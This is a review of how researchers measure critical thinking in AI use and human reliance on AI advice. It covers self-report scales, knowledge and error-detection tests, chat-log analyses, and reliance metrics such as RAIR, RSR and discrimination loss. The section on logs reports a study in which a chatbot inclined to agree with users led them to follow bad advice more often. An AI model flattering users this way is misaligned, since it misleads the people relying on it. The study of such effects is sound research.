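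The wording also mixes degrees of frequency. Five of the 13 items contain "sometimes", three contain "often", and four are about trying to do something. A person who has thought about how AI might change society twice in a year can strongly agree that she sometimes does so, while someone who always compares AI answers with other sources may hesitate to agree that he sometimes does.

A larger problem is that the team removed every item on scepticism and openness, which accounted for 36 of the original 90 items and ten of the 27, leaving none in the final 13. The early pool included items on whether AI answers leave out important viewpoints and on being cautious when an answer agrees strongly with what one already believes. These habits would help people catch the errors Full Fact described, where each stated fact is right but something is missing. A person could score 5 on verification by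 checking every stated fact without ever looking for what the answer omits.

Lau and colleagues could fairly reply that their theory had three parts from the start, and that they added scepticism and openness only to make sure they covered the whole subject. The final cut also gave a clearer structure, in which each item belongs to one facet. But their definition of reflective judgement includes weighing alternatives and not taking AI outputs at face value, which the removed items covered more directly than items about the environment do. The item on staying sceptical was removed because it was related to more than one facet, as would be expected of an attitude central to critical thinking. The last cut also improved the fit only slightly, since the 17-item version already fitted very well.

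The motivation facet has a different gap. All four of its items are about wanting or trying to understand AI, so it can't show whether the effort succeeded. Someone who often watches videos that wrongly explain chatbots as databases of checked facts could truthfully give himself full marks. A machine learning engineer might score lower because she stopped trying to find out how models produce answers once she knew. The team argues that people have to keep making an effort to understand AI systems because the systems change quickly and are hard to see into. That is plausible as a claim about how people learn, but it doesn't address this gap.

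### Is it separate from general critical thinking?

The overall trait correlates at .70 with general disposition, as measured by Sosu's questionnaire, which never mentions AI. Its correlations with its own facets (verification, motivation and reflection) run from .66 to .73, so statistically Sosu's questionnaire behaves almost like a fourth facet.

Part of the overlap comes from how the team built the scale. They based some items on Sosu's questionnaire, including the one on looking at AI sources, and then used the same questionnaire as the comparison.

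Lau and colleagues say their theory predicts the high correlation, since critical thinking about AI should draw on critical thinking in general. As evidence that the scale measures something distinct, they cite its weak relations with attitudes to AI, dependency and attachment. Those results show that it doesn't simply measure how people feel about AI, but not whether it predicts people's judgements of AI answers any better than Sosu's questionnaire does. The participants in the fact-checking study completed only the AI scale and two tasks, so the existing data don't allow that comparison.

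The same goes for AI literacy, and the researchers recommend that future work include a test of it. Until then, knowing a lot about AI might explain both why some people score higher on the questionnaire and why they judge answers better.

### Other questionnaires

In Cong-Lem's CrTAI, students report how they monitor their own reliance on AI, for example whether they pause to consider if they are engaging with AI content or passively accepting it. They also report on their abilities, such as spotting logical inconsistencies in AI responses. These ability items make a high score harder to interpret, because people who miss inconsistencies cannot know how many they have missed.

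The statistical evidence for the CrTAI is much weaker. Its internal consistency is .93, but the exploratory and confirmatory analyses both used only 100 students, and Cong-Lem presents the work as a pilot. Lau and colleagues used separate, larger samples for the two analyses, which reduces the risk of finding a structure that fits only one group.

Cong-Lem's second questionnaire, the GenAI–CrT, is a short form with eight items and four factors. It is not simply a shortened CrTAI, since its factors include evidence evaluation and open-mindedness. The fit was excellent among 233 Vietnamese students, but the factors average only two items each, too few by the rule that led Lau and colleagues to discard their fourth factor. Scores on the GenAI–CrT explained about 7% of the variance in students' confidence in using AI. Confidence is a weak criterion for a critical thinking measure, since overconfident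 users would also score high on it.

The similarly named Critical Thinking in AI Usage Scale retains what Lau and colleagues dropped. It is also based on Sosu's work, specifically his two dimensions of critical openness and reflective scepticism, which proved so closely related that the scale's developers treat them as one factor. Kırcaburun (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, gave the scale's 11 items to 441 students in Turkey and 218 English-speaking students. Heavier AI users score higher on Lau and colleagues' scale but lower on this one. Studies of "critical thinking in AI use" may therefore disagree because they measured different things.

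Kırcaburun's data are also relevant to the problem of one-way wording. The same students completed a questionnaire on epistemic laziness, which includes accepting information from AI without questioning it. That is close to the reverse of an item about questioning what AI presents, so the two sets of scores should have a strong negative correlation, but it was only about −.5. The questionnaires differ in other ways, but this suggests that saying one questions AI is not equivalent to denying that one accepts it blindly.

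Some researchers measure the trait less carefully. *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence*, a study of generative AI users, combines eight items into one score for critical thinking in AI use. Four items use a frequency scale, one uses a confidence scale and three use an agreement scale. Only the three agreement items concern AI, so someone who reads newspapers sceptically but believes whatever a chatbot produces could still get a respectable score.

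Some broader questionnaires on AI literacy also measure critical thinking. In *AI Literacy in Higher Education*, Ranieri, Biagini and Cuomo developed the CAILS for university students. Its 24 items cover knowledge, practical use, critical evaluation and ethics. Verí (2026) reviews such measures in *Beyond AI Literacy* and notes that nobody has yet compared CAILS scores with observed checking of AI outputs. Verí considers the fact-checking task the main advantage of Lau and colleagues' scale.

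The PAUSE self-check, a free web page for private use, avoids several of the problems above. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) describes seven items in each of four areas: reasoning, creativity, learning and communication. Most are about how often a person did something in the last two weeks, which people can report more accurately than what they are generally like. About a third of the items in each area are reversed, and people can mark an item as not applicable. A "not applicable" option would also make Lau and colleagues' scale work better for people who never use AI.

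PAUSE also includes two short tasks, one of which is to find the main flaw in a research claim. Alam gives no overall score, arguing that one number would hide the differences between areas. PAUSE measures how much thinking people hand over to AI, which is not quite the same as how critically they treat its answers. Alam also offers no evidence of reliability or validity, and chose the cut-offs between "mild", "moderate" and "strong" results for legibility. PAUSE may prompt useful reflection, but researchers can't use it as a measure.

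### Replications and translations

As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated or translated Lau and colleagues' scale. Lau and colleagues checked that it works similarly for men and women but not across languages or cultures, which they list as a limitation. They derived the factor structure from US adults with an average age in the forties and ran the retests with young people in Singapore.

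Kırcaburun's study illustrates a problem that a translated questionnaire might have. The 11 items formed the same factor in Turkish and English, and were about as strongly related to it in both. But students with the same underlying disposition could give different ratings in the two languages. Correlations within each group were therefore usable, but the Turkish group's lower average might have come from the wording or from how people there use rating scales. A school system that compared average scores between countries would face the same problem with any scale that had not been shown to produce the same ratings from students with the same disposition in each country.

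### How far self-reports can go

Questionnaires suit some parts of this trait better than others. People are the best source on whether they want to understand AI, since that is largely a matter of their own feelings. But they may misremember how often they check its outputs. A student who accepted ten answers without thinking about them has little to remember, but she is likely to remember the one time she caught an invented reference. People also judge "often" by their own standards, so a fact-checker and a casual user can mean very different things by it.

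There is some evidence that self-ratings can be a poor measure of AI knowledge. Verí pooled three studies in which people rated their own AI literacy and then took a test. The correlation was .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156, so the ratings barely predicted the test scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and the largest had 77% of the weight in the pooled estimate. In a separate study of 288 teachers, correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test were somewhat higher, from .07 to .24.

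These figures don't apply directly to Lau and colleagues' scale, which measures tendencies, not knowledge, and whose scores were modestly related to accuracy in the fact-checking task. But they do make it risky to treat a high self-rating as proof of skill. For workplaces where performance matters, Verí recommends giving people a short verification task alongside the questionnaire.

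## Measuring it by performance

To measure how well people judge AI answers, researchers have to give them answers to judge and compare their decisions with the truth, because people can't report the errors they miss.

The test has to mix correct and incorrect AI outputs. Otherwise, a person could get full marks by accepting everything or rejecting everything. The researchers also have to know which outputs are wrong, so they often write the errors themselves. They also need a record of what each person did, such as accepting a claim, correcting it or opening a source. Many tests now in use lack at least one of these features.

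### Knowledge tests

Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) developed the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (*GLAT*) for university students. Its 20 multiple-choice questions cover what generative AI is, how to use it, how to evaluate its output, and ethics. Performance tests like this are rare. A review that Jin and colleagues cite found 13 self-report measures of AI literacy and three performance tests.

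In one GLAT item, an AI summarizes a research paper as finding that children aged 8 to 12 with more screen time have shorter attention spans. Students choose whether to accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, check the original paper, or compare a summary from another AI tool. The right answer is to check the paper, and 72% of the 200 students in the pilot chose it. Only 27% correctly answered that a language model generates text by predicting the next word, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. So at least 45% of the students knew to check the paper but didn't know how a language model generates text.

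Jin and colleagues dropped five of their original 25 items because those items did little to separate strong students from weak ones. They then gave the test to 355 students and found an internal consistency of .80, which is good for a test of this length. The scores are most precise for students somewhat below average and less precise for the strongest.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether GLAT scores predict how well people work with a chatbot. They had 83 students with backgrounds in medicine, nursing and healthcare interpret charts of nurses' teamwork, first alone and then, using new data, with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. After adjustment for chart-reading skill and results without the chatbot, students who scored one standard deviation higher on the GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot, on average (p = .040, just under the usual .05 threshold). The corresponding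 figure for self-ratings on a ChatGPT literacy questionnaire was −0.16, which was not statistically significant. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.10, so the gap between them is probably not due to chance.

The test therefore did better than self-ratings, but it explained only about 4% of the variance in results beyond the other measures, roughly half as much as skill at reading charts. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about critical thinking. Jin and colleagues designed the chatbot to make few errors and did not plant any, so a student who accepted everything it produced could have done well.

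A later writing study, *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), used GLAT instead of a self-report scale and corrected the scores for guessing. With four options per question, the usual correction subtracts a third of a point for each wrong answer. A student who knows 12 answers and guesses the other eight will get about two of those right, and the correction lowers her score from 14 to 12.

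### Discrimination and suspicion

Asking people to find errors in AI work tests their critical thinking more directly than asking them questions about AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had participants give feedback on AI-generated plans and drafts for several projects, some with errors and some without. It counted accepting a faulty draft as over-reliance and needlessly doubting a sound one as under-reliance, which a test with only faulty drafts could not have measured. It also compared several kinds of prompt meant to make people think before accepting a draft. Participants who got no such prompts had the highest rate of needless doubt, while those who got "what if" prompts missed the most errors.

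Signal detection theory separates discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from suspicion, a general readiness to reject answers. Suppose Omar and Ruth each judge 40 chatbot answers about medicines, of which 20 are wrong. One of the wrong answers gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults as 8 grams instead of 4.

| | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
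| Right answers rejected | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Answers judged correctly | 24 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.59 | 2.12 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.55 | 0.22 |

Omar and Ruth catch the same number of errors, but Omar also throws out most of the right answers. The last two rows use the standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

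Here H is the share of wrong answers a person rejects, and F is the share of right answers they reject. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. Ruth's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the person is inclined to reject answers, and a positive c means they are inclined to accept them.

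Suspicion can be justified. A hospital might want its staff to reject many correct doses if that prevents one fatal mistake. But suspicious people reject more right answers when errors are rarer, so tests in which half the answers are wrong usually understate this harm. At the same rates, if 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, Omar and Ruth would each catch 40 errors, but Omar would reject 570 right answers and Ruth 95. A person who accepted everything would judge 950 answers correctly, compared with Ruth's 895. The percentage of correct judgements is therefore a poor measure of skill when errors are rare, because people who never check can score higher than people who do.

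The same distinction helps in judging whether training works. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course in spotting AI-generated images. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, and their criterion shifted only slightly towards calling images fake, a change that was not statistically significant. Measuring both was useful because the course used 50 AI images and only seven real ones, which might simply have taught the analysts to call more images fake.

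A short test can detect an average gain of that size in a group but not reliably in one person. If Ruth had rejected one right answer instead of two, her d′ would have risen to 2.49, an increase as large as the analysts' average gain.

Experience with chatbots may not improve discrimination. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people distinguished GPT-4's replies from human ones clearly better than chance, with a d′ of 1.36 in one kind of task and 1.10 in another. Neither their discrimination nor their criterion varied systematically with how much they said they used chatbots. This is weaker evidence against self-ratings than the GLAT result, because people rated their use rather than their skill, and they had to recognize machine-written text rather than false claims.

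### Simulated sources in school tests

A student can choose "check the original paper" in a multiple-choice test and never open one in real life. In *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that answers to questions about abstract situations may not match what students would actually do. Their report is the first draft of the framework for assessing media and AI literacy in PISA, the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, which will include the subject for the first time in 2029. They plan to combine short questions with longer tasks in which students choose their own actions and tools.

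In their worked example, the student plays a journalist whose manager sends a news story to verify. The student opens the story in a simulated browser, searches for other sources and looks into who wrote them. She then reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, with links and evidence to support her judgement. If she is still unsure after submitting, she can ask for more time. The test can record both her verdict and how she reached it.

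The example is mostly about judging websites, though. AI comes in only at the end, when students might use a simulated tool to make a picture or polish a caption for a social media post. Other proposed tasks, such as telling accurate chatbot responses from erroneous or manipulative ones, are closer to critical thinking in AI use. The expert group recommends spending a quarter of the testing time on analysing and evaluating, a quarter on creating media, and the rest on three other competences, including ethics and collaboration. A student's result will therefore reflect much more than how well she judges AI answers.

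As of December 2026, the assessment is still in development. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) announced that the OECD has appointed it to run PISA 2029 in more than 90 countries and economies. The expert group responsible for the accompanying questionnaires first met in May 2026, according to the University of Melbourne's *Professor Therese N. Hopfenbeck appointed Chair*. ACER's chief executive says in The Educator's *World’s biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy* that the field trial will take place in 2028 and the main survey in 2029.

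Another international study, ICILS, may produce results sooner. It measures computer and information literacy among 13- and 14-year-olds and will include AI-related tasks in 2028, according to IEA (2025), the association that runs it. These tasks will be in the computational thinking section, which was optional for countries in 2023 but will be compulsory in 2028.

### Logs of what people do

Chat logs record what people do when no one is testing them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers from two public collections of conversations, along with the user's next message after each answer. An AI model classified each message, for example as checking, challenging or accepting the answer. Suppose a chatbot says that, according to an official notice, applications close on Friday. A user who asks where the notice gives that date is checking,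 one who objects that the notice gives Monday is challenging, and one who simply carries on is accepting.

In 28.7% of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, users checked or challenged it. This figure doesn't measure how often people verify answers, because the logs don't record source clicks or independent browsing. A user who looks up a date on an agency's website and then moves on counts as accepting the answer. Biswas and Lin also didn't establish whether the answers were right, so some of the challenges may have been mistaken. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges that the model identified, but nobody measured how many it missed.

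Checking and challenging were concentrated in some conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the time. The task mattered, as 14.0% of conversations about technical help were in this top group, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. The concentration could also reflect a stable disposition to question AI among some people, or a chatbot that kept making mistakes. Biswas and Lin compared conversations, not people, so their data can't separate a user's disposition from the circumstances.

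Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) has a similar limitation. It looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude during one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Polished work may make people less careful, but Anthropic notes that users may have checked it outside the chat, for example by testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague.

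Logs and questionnaires can therefore give different results even when people report their habits honestly. A survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) covers seven ways to verify a chatbot's answer, including searching online, reading the AI's sources and asking an expert. Only one of the seven, asking the AI for a confidence rating, has to happen in the chat, so someone who does the other six every day could appear in the logs to accept every answer.

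Logs are more useful when researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people took a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip with a model that researchers set up to give plausible misinformation. The people who over-relied most often copied whole paragraphs and skipped understanding the task, according to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). They also accepted false information despite hesitating over it, so a pause in the log is not proof of good judgement.

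How much people use a chatbot's advice is also a poor measure of how well they use it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugged machine-learning problems with one of two chatbots, one of which was much more inclined to agree with them. Both groups relied on their chatbots for about the same share of their work, but the group with the agreeable chatbot followed bad advice more often. The researchers could detect this difference only because they had classified each step of the work as appropriate reliance or over-reliance. Research on reliance also has separate measures for taking right advice (RAIR) and resisting wrong advice (RSR).

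### What the tests miss

People who know they are doing an error-finding task have a reason to look for errors. Someone using a chatbot at work may have seen 200 good answers in a row and have no warning that the next one is wrong. A half-hour test can't reproduce the habits people form over months of mostly accurate answers.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones chatbots make on their own. Researchers can easily change a dose or a date and score whether people notice. Omissions like those Full Fact described are harder to plant and score, so tests may leave them out.

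Participants in these tests rarely lose anything by making mistakes. Jin and colleagues paid participants £8 for taking part in the chatbot study, and nobody risked a court fine or a patient's health. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but they could also make them check less carefully. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* raises the possibility that in some fields people defer to AI to protect themselves from blame for errors.

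Test content also ages quickly. In one GLAT item, the answer marked correct is that a language model is unlikely to summarize the latest financial market trends accurately in real time, because its training data may be out of date. A student who knows that many chatbots now search the web could reasonably disagree and lose the mark. Jin and colleagues expect to have to update the test, but new questions make it harder to compare students' scores across years. PISA will face the same problem if it tests students in 2029 on simulated AI tools that its developers designed for a trial in 2028.

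## Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers use "reliance" to mean acting on an AI's answer. Trust is an attitude that makes reliance more likely, but people can have one without the other. Someone who trusts an AI and follows its advice may also be wrong to do so.

### How trust and reliance come apart

Research on AI advice took its definition of trust from older work on autopilots and other automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can observe it directly, whereas they usually have to ask people about trust.

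*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank adviser. A client who does not trust the adviser may still decide that following the advice is the best option, while a client who generally trusts the adviser may conclude that a particular recommendation is wrong.

Trust and reliance can also differ because of circumstances. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, point out that people who trust a system may still do a task themselves if the risks seem high, and that time pressure can make people act as if they trust a system when they don't. For example, someone who trusts a translation tool might still translate a contract by hand, and an employee with five minutes left might paste in a summary she doubts.

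*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that found a moderate correlation (.425) between participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The self-reports therefore explained about 18% of the variance. The paper also reports that participants who made more use of the evidence behind the advice tended to report relying on the system less.

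Lee and See distinguish two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation that can't do the task well, and disuse is rejecting automation that can do it well. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Researchers who study AI advice mostly use the terms over-reliance, for accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, for rejecting correct advice.

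### Three ways to label the same decision

Appropriate reliance means distinguishing correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, credit this definition to Schemmer and colleagues. A junior doctor who suspects that a diagnostic program is wrong but defers to it anyway meets only the first part of the definition.

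When the concern is performance, Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with AI advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. People can be fairly good at telling right advice from wrong and still not meet this high standard.

To measure reliance, researchers often ask for two answers. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants judged whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their minds. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis set out how three views in the research literature label them:

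| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
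| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the participant's first answer, so researchers can apply it without collecting one. The first row shows the drawback. The participant judged a fake review to be genuine, the AI agreed, and the participant kept that answer. The traditional view calls this over-reliance, although the participant would probably have made the same mistake without the AI.

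Schemmer and colleagues developed the appropriateness view to separate being misled by an AI from being wrong already. They leave out the four combinations in which the AI agrees with the person's first answer. If the person then keeps that answer, an observer cannot tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person abandons an answer that the AI has confirmed, it is doubtful whether the result has anything to do with reliance.

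The dominance view comes from Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who study how strongly technology influences people's decisions and whether that influence helps or harms. "Over-reliance" here means switching to the AI's answer, so it can be beneficial. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), this view measures the AI's influence with odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two situations, while the appropriateness view uses simple proportions.

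Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Over-reliance rates from different studies therefore don't always measure the same thing.

### RAIR and RSR

The appropriateness view has two scores. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right:

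RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong:

RSR = cases where the person kept their right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Someone who always takes the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does has the reverse, so neither score alone is evidence of good judgement.

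In Schemmer and colleagues' own results, for example, the group that received advice without explanations had a RAIR of .30 and an RSR of .72. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice. But the low RAIR means that participants also kept their own answer in 70% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. They kept their answers at almost the same rate whether they were right or wrong, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to spot errors.

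Participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they accepted more of both its correct and its incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this as an effect of trust. However, they asked about trust after participants had judged all the reviews, so following the advice may also have affected how much participants said they trusted the AI.

### A worked example

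Suppose a person answers 100 two-option questions, seeing an AI's answer to each after giving an initial answer and before giving a final one. The person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| | Questions | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right at first | 45 | 45 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 30 | 24 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 |
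| Total | 100 | 73 |

The person switched to the AI's answer on 24 of the 30 questions where only the AI was right, so RAIR is 24 / 30 = 0.8. They kept their own answer on 4 of the 10 questions where only they were right, so RSR is 4 / 10 = 0.4.

Without the AI, the person would have got 45 + 10 = 55% right. With it, the person got 73% right. But accepting every AI answer without reading the question would have given 45 + 30 = 75%. Perfect discrimination, which means choosing the correct answer in each disagreement where one side was right, would have given 45 + 30 + 10 = 85%.

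The person had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, since they kept their own answer 40% of the time when it was wrong and only 20% of the time when it was right. But because the AI was right in three disagreements out of four, they got fewer answers right than if they had always accepted its answer. They corrected four of its wrong answers and rejected six of its right ones.

Schemmer and colleagues give the general condition for beating the AI. The answers rescued have to outnumber the answers spoiled:

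RSR × (cases where only the person is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI is right)

Here that would require 4 to be greater than 6. The person would have to be more than three times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, and they were only twice as likely. The required ratio rises as the AI improves. If only the AI were right on 35 questions and only the person on five, the person would have to be more than seven times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. Some scrutiny of a good AI can therefore produce worse results than no scrutiny.

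This arithmetic gives all mistakes equal weight. If accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the four rescued answers prevent more harm than the six spoiled ones cause.

The over-reliance rate in the example also depends on which view is used. On the traditional view, the person over-relied on 21 of the AI's 25 wrong answers, or 84%. On the appropriateness view, they over-relied on six of ten, or 60%, because the 15 questions that both the person and the AI got wrong don't count.

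### Whether it is fair to judge by outcomes

All of these scores depend on whether the AI turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) objects that people can't know this when they decide whether to rely on it. The paper asks whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly.

In their second example, two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail. The AI predicts that neither borrower will default, and a bank clerk accepts both predictions. One borrower repays and the other defaults. If reliance is judged by outcomes, the clerk relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, even though the clerk had no information that distinguished them.

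Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead. On this standard, reliance is appropriate if people accept advice when they should expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. For example, if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should accept the AI's answer when unsure, and a rare AI error doesn't make that a bad decision.

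How well people can expect to do with an AI's advice depends on what they know. If they know only the AI's past record, their best strategy is to always follow whichever has been more accurate, themselves or the AI, and this can't make them more accurate than both. They can do better if they recognize the types of case in which the AI is more or less reliable. Fok and Weld mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to fail there. People can also use the direction of the advice. If a system rarely gives false positives, for instance, they can accept its positive results and scrutinize only the negative ones.

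Some researchers combine the two standards. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is accurate, "or more precisely, where it is more accurate than humans". They also want people not to rely on it when it is inaccurate or, ideally, whenever it is wrong. The clerk with the two loans could meet the first part of this definition and fail the last.

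The objection is strongest when nobody could detect the error. Schemmer and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognize, from random errors, which have no pattern. They say that if an AI makes only random errors, people should always follow it if it performs better on average than they do, and never follow it if it performs worse. They also regard a RAIR and RSR of 1 as a theoretical goal that people are unlikely to reach in practice.

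It is much weaker for errors that people could have found. The lawyers in the Avianca case could not have defended themselves by showing that ChatGPT was usually right, because looking up one citation would have exposed the problem. Fok and Weld's list of what people might base their expectations on includes the AI's record, the details of the case, the recommendation and any explanation, but not what people could learn by consulting another source. A fair standard would have to include that too, at least when checking takes little effort compared with the harm an error could do.

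People can also rely on an AI well and still get poor results. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but gives explanations that let people see exactly when it is right. With its help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly, but Blake is still wrong nearly half the time. A reliance score measures how well people use advice, which doesn't show whether they know the subject.

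### Following too often and following the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a reasonable strategy in a way that researchers can calculate. It separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

The first measure is the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which a person follows the AI. In the worked example, the person and the AI disagreed on 40 questions. The person followed the AI on 30 of them, 24 where it was right and six where it was wrong, so their reliance level was 30 / 40 = 75%.

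Guo and colleagues compare this with an ideal decision-maker who sees the question, the person's answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and chooses accordingly. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it less often. By this definition, accepting a single wrong answer from the AI is not enough to show over-reliance.

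The calculation uses four scores, which can be in money, accuracy or any other payoff:

- R₀ is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- B is the real person's score.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that combining the two sets of answers could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

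Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Suppose the questions in the worked example contain enough clues to settle every disagreement. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the 30 questions where it alone was right, which is 75% of the disagreements. The real person also followed it 75% of the time, so R and Rᵐ are both 85 and the reliance loss is zero. The discrimination loss is (85 − 73) / (85 − 75) = 1.2. Telling this person to trust the AI either more or less would not fix the problem, because they followed it as often as they should have, but not always on the right questions.

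Suppose instead that the questions contain no clues. The best policy would be to follow the AI every time, which would score 75. Someone who kept their own answer in ten disagreements chosen at random would score 70 on average. The person in the example also kept their own answer ten times and scored 73, which is three points better than choosing at random but two points worse than always following the AI.

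The result therefore depends on how much the ideal decision-maker could know, which researchers have to estimate. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats every case in the data as unique, with a known outcome. This makes the ideal decision-maker nearly all-knowing and brings back some of the problem with judging by outcomes. They report that a more cautious analysis, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

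Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI too often, but find that this lowered their performance very little and that most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

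In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that such a study is poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together.

A single overall score can hide this distinction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants did not get measurably better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Likewise, if people who score high on a critical thinking questionnaire reject more wrong answers, they may simply be more suspicious of all answers.

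### Base rates

A base rate is how common something is overall, regardless of the details of any one case. People tend to give base rates too little weight, which makes it harder to decide when to believe an AI.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain the problem with breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it will find eight of the ten cancers and raise 99 false alarms. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, far fewer than most people expect from a test that seems accurate.

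A symptom checker might recognize most cases of a rare disease and still be wrong most of the time when it suggests that disease, because its false alarms outnumber the cases it correctly identifies. A user who knows only the system's overall accuracy will be too ready to believe such a suggestion.

Unbalanced training data can make this worse. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten nonspecific symptoms. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and answered again. They worked with two versions of the AI, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if the developers collected it during an outbreak.

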